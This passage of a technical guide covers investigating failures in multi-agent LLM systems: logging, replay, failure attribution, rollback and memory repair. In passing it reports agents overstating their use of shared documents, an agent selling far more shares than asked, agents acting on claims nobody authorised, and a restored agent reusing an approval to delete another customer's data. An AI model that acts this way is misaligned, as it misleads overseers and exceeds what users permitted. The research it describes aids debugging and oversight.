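| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry log led to false alarms because it didn't record approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. The checks that didn't use a model missed only rules that a summary had reworded without losing any names or numbers. Links between each piece of text and its sources mattered most for finding the faulty step. Without them, the share of faulty steps correctly identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

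The records take little time to write and little space to store. Writing one took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers need about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the checks that call a model and the storage for full transcripts and screenshots.

The detection rates are probably too optimistic, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the records, chose the faults and injected them, and the faults closely match the fields in the records. For example, one fault leaves the server's cache in its old state after a rollback, and only their records have a field for the cache. The test shows that these fields can reveal these faults, but not how many failures in ordinary use would be of these kinds. Shah and Kathrotia also say that nobody has measured how well the model-based check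 for lost rules works on real failures, and that the system still needs testing in production.

None of the six faults resembled the Claude Code bug. Transfer records could have revealed that bug, but only if the harness had built them from what the model finally received. A record of what the harness was supposed to send would have looked normal.

### Establishing what each agent knew

When several agents work at once, their records also have to show the order of events, but clocks on different computers disagree slightly. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, treats each timestamp as a range, $[t - \varepsilon,\ t + \varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely clock error. If the ranges for two events overlap, the timestamps can't establish which came first.

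Suppose each agent's clock may be wrong by up to two seconds. One agent records lowering the purchase limit from $300 to $200 at 10:00:03, and another records placing a $250 order at 10:00:05. The true times lie between 10:00:01 and 10:00:05 for the change and between 10:00:03 and 10:00:07 for the order, so the order may have come first. The timestamps would have to be more than four seconds apart to establish which happened first.

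Even when the order of events is certain, it doesn't show what an agent knew when it acted. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of an agent that merges a code change after the tests pass. The testing agent has since found a failure, but its message hasn't reached the merging agent. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so the merging agent appears to have ignored it.

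A *vector clock* avoids this misreading. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the system and works as follows:

1. It adds one to its own counter whenever it does something.
2. It sends all its counters with every message.
3. When it receives a message, it compares the two sets of counters and keeps the higher value for each agent.

Suppose the finance agent's fifth event was lowering the limit. If the purchasing agent's record shows "finance: 4" at the time of the order, the purchasing agent had not yet received news of the change. The fix is to make it check the limit before ordering, since rewriting its instructions would not help. If all shared state passes through one store, a simpler method works. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a single log of operations whose length serves as the clock, so each read records the log's current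 length.

The store should also record which version it gave to each agent, so that the log shows when an agent used an outdated one. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a stale read in which two agents rely on version 3 of a database description after a third agent has replaced it with version 4. The two agents write a script and tests for the wrong database, and nothing reports an error.

Asking the agents what they used is much less reliable. Khan found that agents overstated their use of shared documents by 32% according to a judge model and 49% according to a human annotator. The store's log for a single step is also incomplete, because agents keep relying on text they fetched earlier. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of the references in a step matched a request in that same step, so the log has to cover the whole session. Even then, it can show what an agent received but not whether the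 model used it.

### Replaying a run and running it again

An investigator with good records can try to reproduce the failure in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Method | What stays the same | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every recorded output | All results from models and tools | How the harness handled those results |
| Replay up to a chosen step, then run live | Everything before that step | What the system does from that point |
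| Run again from the start | The request and the settings | How often the system fails at this task |

In the first method, the harness runs normally, but each call to a model or a tool returns the recorded answer. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this and can also run selected steps live. In one of its six test cases, an agent sold about $190,000 of shares when the user had asked for about $1,000. The tool can return the model's mistaken order from the record while running a new version of the trading code on a test account, to see whether the new code blocks the order.

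Recording added 23 microseconds per call, and 20 full replays of the six cases gave identical results. But the cases were small, with simulated models and one agent each, and the tool doesn't yet record tool calls that run at the same time.

A replay also goes wrong if a step depends on something outside the record, such as a clock or a database. The Claude Code bug depended on a clock, so a replay that ran through the recorded session in a few seconds, without simulating the idle hour, would not have triggered it.

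In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the second and third methods on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Their tool saves each request and answer in order. During a replay, it returns a saved answer only if the new request matches the saved one, and stops at the first difference.

Running the agents again from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% when the recorded steps were replayed up to the faulty one and the rest was run live. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when two or three steps were replayed, as in most cases, and about 26 points when at least nine were. Some replays still differed because the world had changed. In one, Wikipedia had answered the original request but refused the new one because of too much traffic.

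Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, with the model at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. So an investigator who reruns a failed job once and sees it succeed has learned very little about the cause.

Even a replay that looks exact may leave the system in a different state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched in two attempts. They reproduced 42 runs with the declared settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

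Most of the difference came from printed text about login tokens, because the login code picks their expiry times at random. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the counts were 66 and 70. An investigator who demands identical text may therefore reject many replays that reached the right state.

Two replays can also have matching text and databases but behave differently afterwards. In one case, two replays agreed on every check, but the same password-reset request then stored a different code in each because their random-number generators were at different positions. In another test, the next program could use a saved login after one replay but got an "unauthorised" error after the other. If a replay will continue into live steps, the harness needs to save login tokens and the state of the random-number generator as well as the files and databases.

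### Keeping evidence without exposing people

Records detailed enough for a replay contain users' messages, customers' data and sometimes passwords. Deleting these sensitive parts makes it harder for investigators to identify the agent and step at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of investigation, avoided the problem by recording only public test tasks without real users, which a company investigating its own failures can't do.

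Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Where the Evidence Lives*. In one simulated case, an agent returned 16 records belonging to customer B instead of 64 belonging to customer A. The researchers shared the logs in different forms with a program that proposed repairs, then tried to identify the customers from the same logs.

Replacing recognisable names and addresses with placeholders made the logs less useful for repair and usually left the customer identifiable. The repair program got the right result in all 210 faulty runs with the original logs but in only 140 with the placeholders, which hid the fact that the records belonged to the wrong customer. A search still singled out the requested customer in 225 of 240 runs because identifiers remained in encoded text and unlabelled fields.

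Two alternatives defeated that search and still allowed all 210 repairs. The system that exports the log can compare the identities itself and report only the result, such as "none of these records belongs to the customer in the request". Or it can replace each identity with a pseudonym that stays the same within a run, so the reader can make the comparison. The pseudonyms should change between runs so that an attacker can't link one customer's runs. A second repair program fixed all 42 of its faulty runs with pseudonyms but only 39 with reported comparisons, which is a reason to test an export with the program that will read it.

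Neither method guarantees anonymity. With either method's logs, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs. Removing certain counts stopped this attack without affecting the first program's repairs. The data and faults were artificial. Xu and colleagues also designed the pseudonyms for the same kinds of identifier that their search looked for, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

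For records kept inside a company, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access and putting only hashes in the ordinary records. Hashes of identifiers should use a secret key, because otherwise anyone with a list of customers could hash each name and look for a match.

They also point out that a company has to keep a transcript for as long as any memory derived from it is in use. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps memories for a year, an investigator who finds "the $300 limit no longer applies" in the memory store after two months won't be able to read the email it came from.

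## Naming the agent and the step at fault

An investigator with a good record of a failed run can try to work out which agent caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. Developers use the answer to decide what to repair, but it depends on both the record and the definition of fault.

Suppose a user with a $300 monthly limit asks for a new monitor, and three agents produce this trace:

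1. The researcher reads the order log and writes that the user has spent $120 this month.
2. The researcher reads an old message and writes that the limit is $500.
3. The verifier, whose job is to compare these figures with the finance record, approves them without looking.
4. The buyer orders a $240 monitor, which takes the month's total to $360.

The most common definition looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it roughly like this:

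$$i^* = \min\{i : \Delta_i = 1\}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is 1 if correcting step $i$ would turn the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Step 1 was right. Correcting step 2 would have given the buyer the $300 limit, so $i^*$ is 2 and the researcher is at fault.

TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, uses a different rule. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. Under this rule, the verifier at step 3 is at fault. The paper also gives a formula that picks the first step after which every possible continuation fails. Taken literally, the formula picks the buyer's step, because the buyer could still have checked the limit before ordering. The written rule picks the verifier only because it also takes each agent's job into account.

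Other definitions cover runs with several errors. *ASCon* (2026) defines the answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, which here would include both the researcher and the verifier. For runs that no single correction would fix, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Two investigators can agree about what happened and still name different agents, so an investigator should state the rule used to assign fault as well as the agent's name. Blaming the researcher agent suggests making it read the limit from the finance record, while blaming the verifier suggests enforcing the check, which could also catch wrong figures from other agents.

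Experts often disagree too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought had caused the failure in 289 runs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. People may disagree because they expect different strategies. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks starting with code was fine.

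TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one agent and one step for each run. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some answers that a benchmark counts as wrong may therefore be defensible.

### How often models find the right step

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for identifying the agent and the step at fault. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best result was 53.5% accuracy for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

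Its logs contain what the agents wrote, but not everything they received. TraceElephant added the missing inputs in 2026. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, with descriptions of the agents and a working copy of each system. A model that could search the full traces named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step, the figures were 66.7% and 33.3%.

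Removing the agents' inputs reduced accuracy in identifying the agent at fault from 66% to 56%, and in identifying the step from 30% to 19%. Also removing the descriptions of the system reduced these figures to 54% and 17%.

TraceElephant's main results are also for cases where the investigator knows the correct answer to the agents' task. Without that answer, the model working from full traces correctly named the step at fault in 26.1% of runs.

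Two newer methods try to stop models from picking the most visible mistake instead of the one that mattered. DCFA builds a graph of how the steps depend on each other:

1. A model lists the steps that look wrong, with reasons.
2. It links earlier steps to later ones. It adds a link only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
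3. From the graph, the trace and the task's correct answer, it proposes a decisive step.
4. A smaller model tests nearby steps. It predicts the outcome if the agents had done everything correctly up to step $i$, and measures how close that outcome is to the right answer, $S(i)$. The credit for step $i$ is $S(i) - S(i-1)$.
5. The method follows the links in both directions for as long as the credit is positive, then chooses the decisive step from this short list.

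In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three agents had to find a missing character in a program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA identified step 12 as the step at fault because correcting it gave the largest predicted improvement. No one reran the agents, so this improvement is only a model's estimate.

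Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the symptom:

1. It finds the step where the wrong answer appears, or the last step if the agents never gave an answer.
2. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It traces back from the symptom to everything that contributed to it. Then it goes forwards, marking where agents introduced, passed on, changed or corrected an error. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
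4. It takes up to two candidates from the chain of errors and up to two from the loops.
5. A model judges which candidate's correction would have prevented the failure.

EMFA's search for loops mattered most on shorter runs, where removing it reduced step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%. EMFA doesn't rerun the agents.

Current models do about as well without either method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave these models the transcripts with a plain prompt. The table shows step accuracy on Who&When, where the shorter runs average about 9 steps and the longer ones about 52.

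| Method | Runs scored | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | All 184 | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| DCFA, average over six models | All 184 | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | All 184 | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | About half | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompt, Opus 4.8 | About half | 46.0% | 39.3% |

These comparisons are rough. The plain-prompt scores for longer runs are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, so the gap between the two current models is a single run. EMFA's higher score is more impressive because DCFA receives the task's correct answer and EMFA doesn't. But EMFA's scores depend on the model it uses, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash they were only 40.5% and 24.6%. None of these results shows how much DCFA or EMFA would add to a flagship model from late 2026.

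An investigator should probably begin with a plain prompt to a current model, which is also faster, taking 15 seconds per run compared with about 300 for DCFA. But even the best of these results miss the right step in nearly half of the shorter runs and about 60% of the longer ones. The agent is easier to identify, and Opus 5 named the right one in 82.1% of the longer runs. It makes sense to use the model's answer to narrow the search, and to treat the step it names as a candidate.

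### High scores from shortcuts

Always blaming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time in the test sets that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. Because no action had made success impossible, the point where the agent gave up was by convention labeled as the step at fault, and this was usually at the end.

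When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could confirm an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 (11.1%). On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only a step's position. An omission may involve no wrong action, so the investigator should look for what the agent failed to do and when it last had the chance to do it.

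When researchers inject errors into runs, they create another shortcut, because the injected steps can be easy to recognise. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs with known causes, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then injecting one error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on runs of a text-game agent. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't check one step against another, yet it found the injected error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them.

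Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on the same benchmark, and these models scored 99.7–100% because they had learned that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the injected error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

The AFTraj benchmark includes both injected errors and natural ones, which agents made by themselves. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A developer choosing an attribution tool should therefore check how well it performs on natural failures, preferably from a system similar to their own.

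### Why several agents make blame harder to assign

In a system with several agents, an error can show up many steps later, in another agent's work. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialised agents, models found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until a much later search fails.

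Agents also repeat one another. Suppose a plan and a status report repeat the researcher's $500 limit, and the buyer reads all three. Correcting one copy may not save the run, because the buyer still has the others. An investigator who tests the copies one at a time could wrongly conclude that the limit didn't matter. The investigator has to correct the limit and rerun from a point before the agents copied it.

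Two unrelated errors can each be enough to cause the failure. Suppose the researcher writes $500 and the buyer reads a note in shared memory that no limit applies. Correcting either error alone leaves the other to cause the failure, so $\Delta_i$ is 0 for every step and the formula for the decisive error has no answer.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility between interacting steps with *Shapley values*. A step's Shapley value is the average improvement from correcting it, taken over every order in which the steps could be corrected. With the two unrelated errors, the run is saved only by the second correction, whichever error is corrected first, so each error gets a share of ½. In the four-step trace, correcting either the researcher or the verifier is enough, so the first correction saves the run and the second adds nothing. The shares are again ½ each, even though this trace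 needs only one correction and the unrelated errors need two. The investigator should therefore report which combinations of corrections worked, as well as any shares.

The formal definitions in TraceElephant, EMFA and the benchmark by In and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so they don't cover simultaneous actions. If two agents share a $300 budget and each places a $200 order at the same time, both orders are reasonable given what the agents have read. Withholding either one would keep the user within the limit, so there is no clear reason to blame one agent rather than the other.

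A rule that picks the earliest step at fault would blame whichever order the log lists first, even though the clocks may not be accurate enough to show which came first. A better explanation is that the orders conflicted because nothing had reserved the money. Blaming one agent could lead a developer to rewrite its instructions and leave the conflict in place.

### Testing a suspected cause by rerunning

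Reading a transcript cannot show whether an error caused the failure or just occurred in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about a cause in an agent's history needs a test. The investigator restores the system to a saved point, changes only what the agent sees, and lets it continue. They describe four kinds of change:

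- **Correct an error** in the history.
- **Change the apparent source** of a statement without changing its words.
- **Replace the text** with harmless text of the same length.
- **Insert an error**, an old value or a compaction summary into a history that didn't have it.

Changing the apparent source of the $500 figure could show whether the buyer relied on it because the verifier had approved it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning.

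The saved point has to come before any action the error led to. If the buyer has already placed the order, correcting the limit in its history won't bring the total back under $300.

As in Liu and Lu's replays, a restored system can differ from the original if the saved state leaves out the position of the random-number generator. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 such states, copies of the same state always agreed, but up to 20 of the states behaved differently from the original run. An investigator should therefore compare an unchanged rerun with the original run, not just with another rerun.

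Reruns can also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restarted failed runs of a back-office agent at a random step without changing anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. If each attempt had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, five attempts would blame an innocent step with probability

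$$1 - (1 - 0.277)^5 \approx 0.80$$

Canale and Soulis correct for this by comparing two sets of reruns from the same step:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

In one study, 13 models read 62 failed runs, chose one step in each and proposed a single replacement action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points, but no two models differed by more than chance could explain. In five of the runs, no model proposed an action that led to success. Every run had only one agent, so repairs might be harder to find in multi-agent systems.

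In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and seven of the new versions succeeded in 5 of 5 reruns, compared with 1 of 5 for the original. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it had missed, which succeeded in 3 of 5 reruns instead of 0 of 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which reduced the number of successes from 3 to 0. A correction that works shows where someone can repair a run, which may not be where the run first went wrong.

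With five reruns, an investigator can detect only large effects. If a change made no difference, a result as lopsided as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would occur about 2% of the time, and 3 of 5 against 0 of 5 about 8%. An investigator who tests many candidates will see some results like these by chance, and should retest the promising ones.

### From the symptom to a finding

To find the cause of a real failure, an investigator can combine these methods:

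1. **State the symptom** and what success would have looked like. Here the month's total was $360, and it should have been at most $300.
2. **Work back from the symptom.** For each step, ask what information it used and which earlier step supplied it. The transfer records should answer this. ErrorProbe, a method described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), automates this tracing and checks suspected steps by running tools.
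3. **List the candidates**, including checks that an agent skipped and actions that it never took. Ask models from different families to add to the list, because In and colleagues found that such combinations ranked causes better than any one model. Ask each model more than once. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same runs, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.
4. **Rerun without changes.** Restore the system to a point before the earliest candidate, disconnect its tools from real accounts, and run it ten times. This shows how often it succeeds by luck.
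5. **Change one input** and run it ten more times. Then undo the change and test the next candidate.
6. **Test pairs** if no single change works, or if several do. Five candidates make ten pairs, which means 100 reruns, so it helps to keep the list short.

For the monitor, the results might look like this:

| Change | Runs that stayed within the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| The researcher's note gives the $300 limit | 9 of 10 |
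| The verifier's input includes the finance record | 8 of 10 |
| Both | 10 of 10 |

The investigator can then report that the researcher introduced the wrong limit at step 2, that the verifier missed it at step 3, and that correcting either step prevents most of the overspending. This report is more useful than naming a single agent, and it is accurate under either definition of fault.

For two candidates, A and B, the pattern of results suggests what to report:

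| Correct only A | Correct only B | Correct both | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | A is a cause, and there is no evidence against B |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either correction is enough |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The run needs both corrections |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The list is missing a cause, or the run was already beyond saving |

When correcting either agent's step would have prevented the failure, the investigator still has to check whether one agent could see the other's work before acting. The verifier saw the researcher's finished work and missed the error. The two agents that each spent $200 could not have seen each other's orders, so the finding is a conflict between their actions. Running the agents one after the other can confirm this.

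## Correcting an error that several agents have copied

Finding and correcting the original error leaves in place whatever other agents have already written or done because of it. Take the false note that the $300 limit no longer applies, which a second agent repeated in a report. By the time someone notices, an accounting agent has used it to forecast next month's spending. A buying agent has recorded in its private memory that it can order freely, and has bought a $240 monitor, which raised the month's total from $120 to $360.

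A repair should go in this order:

1. Stop further writes. The harness blocks changes to shared files and memory, pauses background jobs that merge memories, and holds purchases and other outside actions. It also withdraws the suspect note so that no agent can read it.
2. Establish the true value from its source, which here is the finance department's record.
3. Find the copies of the claim and the conclusions that agents drew from it.
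4. Retire or recompute them. The harness marks the note as superseded, for example, and the accounting agent makes a new forecast with the $300 limit.
5. Undo outside actions or compensate for them, by cancelling the monitor or getting approval for the extra $60.
6. Restart the agents from the repaired state.
7. Check that none of them still acts on the claim.

Changing the order can undo the work or make it harder:

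| Change to the order | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Searching before stopping writes | An agent makes a new copy somewhere the investigator has already looked |
| Retiring entries before establishing the true value | The investigator restores the previous entry, which gives the even older limit of $500 |
| Deleting the note before finding its copies | The links from the note to its copies disappear with it |
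| Cancelling the order before retiring the copies | The buying agent reads its private memory and orders the monitor again |
| Restarting before dealing with outside actions | The agents plan around a total that is about to change |
| Checking only before the restart | The stored records look right, but an agent resumes with the old claim in its context |

An outside action with a deadline is an exception. If the shop will dispatch the monitor in ten minutes, someone should cancel the order by hand before starting at step 1.

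### Rolling back one agent

Rewinding a single agent's transcript to a point before the mistake, the obvious repair, does not undo file changes or unsend emails, and it removes the agent's record of both.

Some newer tools save more than the transcript. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of security failures in agent recovery, DeltaBox restores files and running processes, and AgentRewind saves the agent's context together with its environment. Crab, another such tool, selects what to save by monitoring which changes are visible to the operating system. This can avoid a lot of work because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, most of an agent's turns change nothing that a recovery would need.

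Correcting the transcript and files may not remove an error if the server keeps its cached calculations. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a leftover cache changed 25 of 63 decisions. The agent had to send a sensitive document, and the task authorised only the finance desk to receive it. An earlier branch had named a different recipient. The application rejected that branch and deleted it from the transcript, but the session kept the cache.

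Zhang and Yang then sent the model the same text twice, once with the leftover cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript, so only the cache could explain a difference. In all 25 decisions that changed, the model chose the wrong recipient with the leftover cache, which it never did with the rebuilt one. In seven of the 25, the deleted branch had only mentioned that recipient, with no instruction to use it.

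The usual precautions did not solve the problem. In a test on five of the seven models, Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own rollback feature and confirmed that the saved conversation no longer contained the branch. The cache still changed 25 of 45 decisions. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced that number to 14. Repairing the cache worked, whether by rebuilding it, cutting it back to its length before the branch, or restoring an earlier copy.

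The seven models were fairly small (3.8 to 36 billion parameters), and three never acted on the leftover cache. Nobody outside the commercial providers knows how their servers behave in this situation. When a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest noting that in the rollback record and changing the beginning of the next prompt so the server can't reuse the old calculations.

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so it sends the money again. The bank does not recognise the repeat because the agent has generated a new reference number, and the recipient gets $1,000. In a simulation of this kind of failure, the agent duplicated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10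 trials without one.

Request identifiers and records of used approvals therefore have to be kept in a log that a restore does not roll back. Zheng and colleagues rewound an agent to the moment after a manager had approved one deletion, then used that approval to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but never when it also kept a list of used approvals.

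Their proposed fix, ACRFence, would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a model would compare each new request with the log. If the request repeated a logged action, the system would return the recorded result. If it was different, the agent would have to declare a new branch of work before going ahead. Zheng and colleagues had not built the system yet, and the model could make mistakes when comparing requests. They also looked at 12 popular agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action happens only once.

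### Restoring several agents to the same point

Rolling back one agent in a team can make its records contradict the others'. Suppose the limit is $300, the team has spent $120, and this happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves the buyer's state |
| 10:05 | The buyer orders a $150 monitor and tells the accountant |
| 10:06 | The accountant records a total of $270 |
| 10:10 | The buyer crashes, and the harness restores its state from 10:00 |

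The accountant now has a message that the buyer has no record of sending. The buyer orders the monitor again and reports the order. If the accountant mistakes the second message for a repeat of the first, its total stays at $270, but the team has spent $420.

A *consistent checkpoint* rules this out. If it includes the receipt of a message, it must also include the sending. It may include the sending without the receipt, because a message may be in transit when the harness saves the states, but it must then include the message itself, or the message will be lost.

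The difficulty is that agents on different computers cannot all save their state at exactly the same moment. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, solved this for ordinary programs with a special message called a marker:

1. One program saves its state and immediately sends a marker to every program it can send messages to.
2. When another program receives its first marker, it saves its own state before doing anything else and sends markers in turn.
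3. It then keeps a copy of any message that arrives from each of the other programs until that program's marker arrives. These messages were in transit, so they belong to the checkpoint.

This method requires messages between any two programs to arrive in the order they were sent. In the example, the buyer would save its state at 10:00 and send a marker straight away. The marker would reach the accountant before the message about the monitor, so the accountant's saved state could not include that message. The combined checkpoint is always a state the system could have passed through, though the system may never have been in exactly that state.

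Agents also communicate through shared files and memories. To save a consistent checkpoint, the harness has to treat writing a note as sending a message and reading the note as receiving it. With a small team, it's simpler to pause every agent, wait for messages to arrive, and save everything.

Without a consistent checkpoint, the harness also has to roll the accountant back to before 10:06. It then has to roll back any agent that has acted on a message the accountant sent since then, and so on, which can undo hours of work because of one message.

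A consistent checkpoint can still be wrong. If the harness saved it after every agent had read the false note about the limit, restoring it leaves every agent with the false note. Going back further discards more correct work, and no rollback undoes what has already happened in the shop. Rollback is therefore best for errors that someone notices quickly. When an error is weeks old, it is usually better to keep the current state and look for copies of the error.

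### Finding the copies

The most direct way to find copies is to trace their provenance. If every stored item links to the items it came from, a program can start at the false note and follow the links forward to the report, the forecast and the private memory.

Few memory systems carry a correction through to the entries that depend on it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deleted, corrected or replaced items in six existing systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent afterwards. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark on which memory systems scored only 3% when a change had to reach dependent entries.

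MemoRepair, Zhao and colleagues' own system, withdraws everything the links lead to before it repairs anything. This left none of the affected items available, but that result follows from the design as long as the links are complete. When the researchers removed some of the links at random, the system missed far more items than the number of missing links would suggest:

| Links missing | Affected items still available | Missed at the end of a 20-link chain |
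|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |

The last column is a simple calculation for comparison. If a program can reach an item only through 20 links, and each is missing with probability $p$, it will miss the item with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}$$

The match may be partly coincidental, since real links form a network, not a single chain. But it shows how much small gaps matter, because one missing link hides everything beyond it.

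Some links are missing because they are hard to record. If an agent reads the false note and later writes "we can order the better chair", that entry doesn't mention a limit. The harness could link each new entry to everything the agent had read, but agents read so much that this would flag most of the store. StateMem's dependency check had a milder form of this problem, flagging values that were still correct. Summaries can also destroy links by merging many sources into one paragraph.

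Ding and colleagues note that a provenance log nobody can alter helps trace errors but makes it impossible to erase a person's data on request. Storing only hashes in the log eases this conflict, because the company can delete the text and keep the links.

When the links are incomplete, the investigator can search for the claim's key words and numbers, then review whatever agents wrote after they first read the note, starting with entries about money. The search should cover every kind of store. In ChatGPT, for instance, users have to delete something separately from saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps, according to Ding and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's documentation.

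### When merging removes the limits on a claim

An investigator who finds a copy may still be unable to tell whether it is valid. For example, "Orders under $100 need no approval" looks like company policy, even if it began as a supplier's suggestion that a memory system later merged with other notes.

This is authority collapse, and the figure of 48 out of 49 combinations comes from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise its use, such as a document or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models then saved memories from the conversations under each of seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real memory systems.

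The 48 combinations include every one that made the error at least once, and their error rates ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%. The one combination that never made the error was no safer, because it saved none of the 350 unauthorised claims. Across all combinations, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with their limits intact, and saved 17.8% without them. The models therefore dropped the limits from about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they saved.

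When these memories gave agents a claim without its source, the agents took the action 50.3% of the time when it was forbidden and 49.4% of the time when it was allowed, so they could not tell the two cases apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate label that stated what the claim could authorise reduced it to 5.8%.

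A model can assign the labels instead of a person. When one did so in a test of the whole process, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, roughly 40%, because labels can't restore facts that the memory system never saved.

After authority collapse, an investigator repairing a store without labels has to go back to the original transcripts to find out which rules the user really gave. The repair can also cause authority collapse again if a model merges the corrected entries to tidy them up. It is safer to write each corrected entry from its original source, with a label, and to keep automatic merging off until the repair is finished. Lam and colleagues also recommend checking every new entry for contradictions before merging it, but they have not tested this.

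### Deleting a shared memory or repairing it

Deleting the whole memory is quick, and nobody has to find every copy of the error within that store. An agent can also do better with an empty memory than with an outdated one. Ding and colleagues cite a study where this happened when an old conclusion had lost its source.

But deletion also removes correct entries, including rules such as "ask before ordering" and corrections of earlier mistakes. If several people share the memory, one person's error causes them all to lose their entries. Deletion also leaves the agents' private memories and current contexts unchanged, so an agent may write the false claim back into the empty store.

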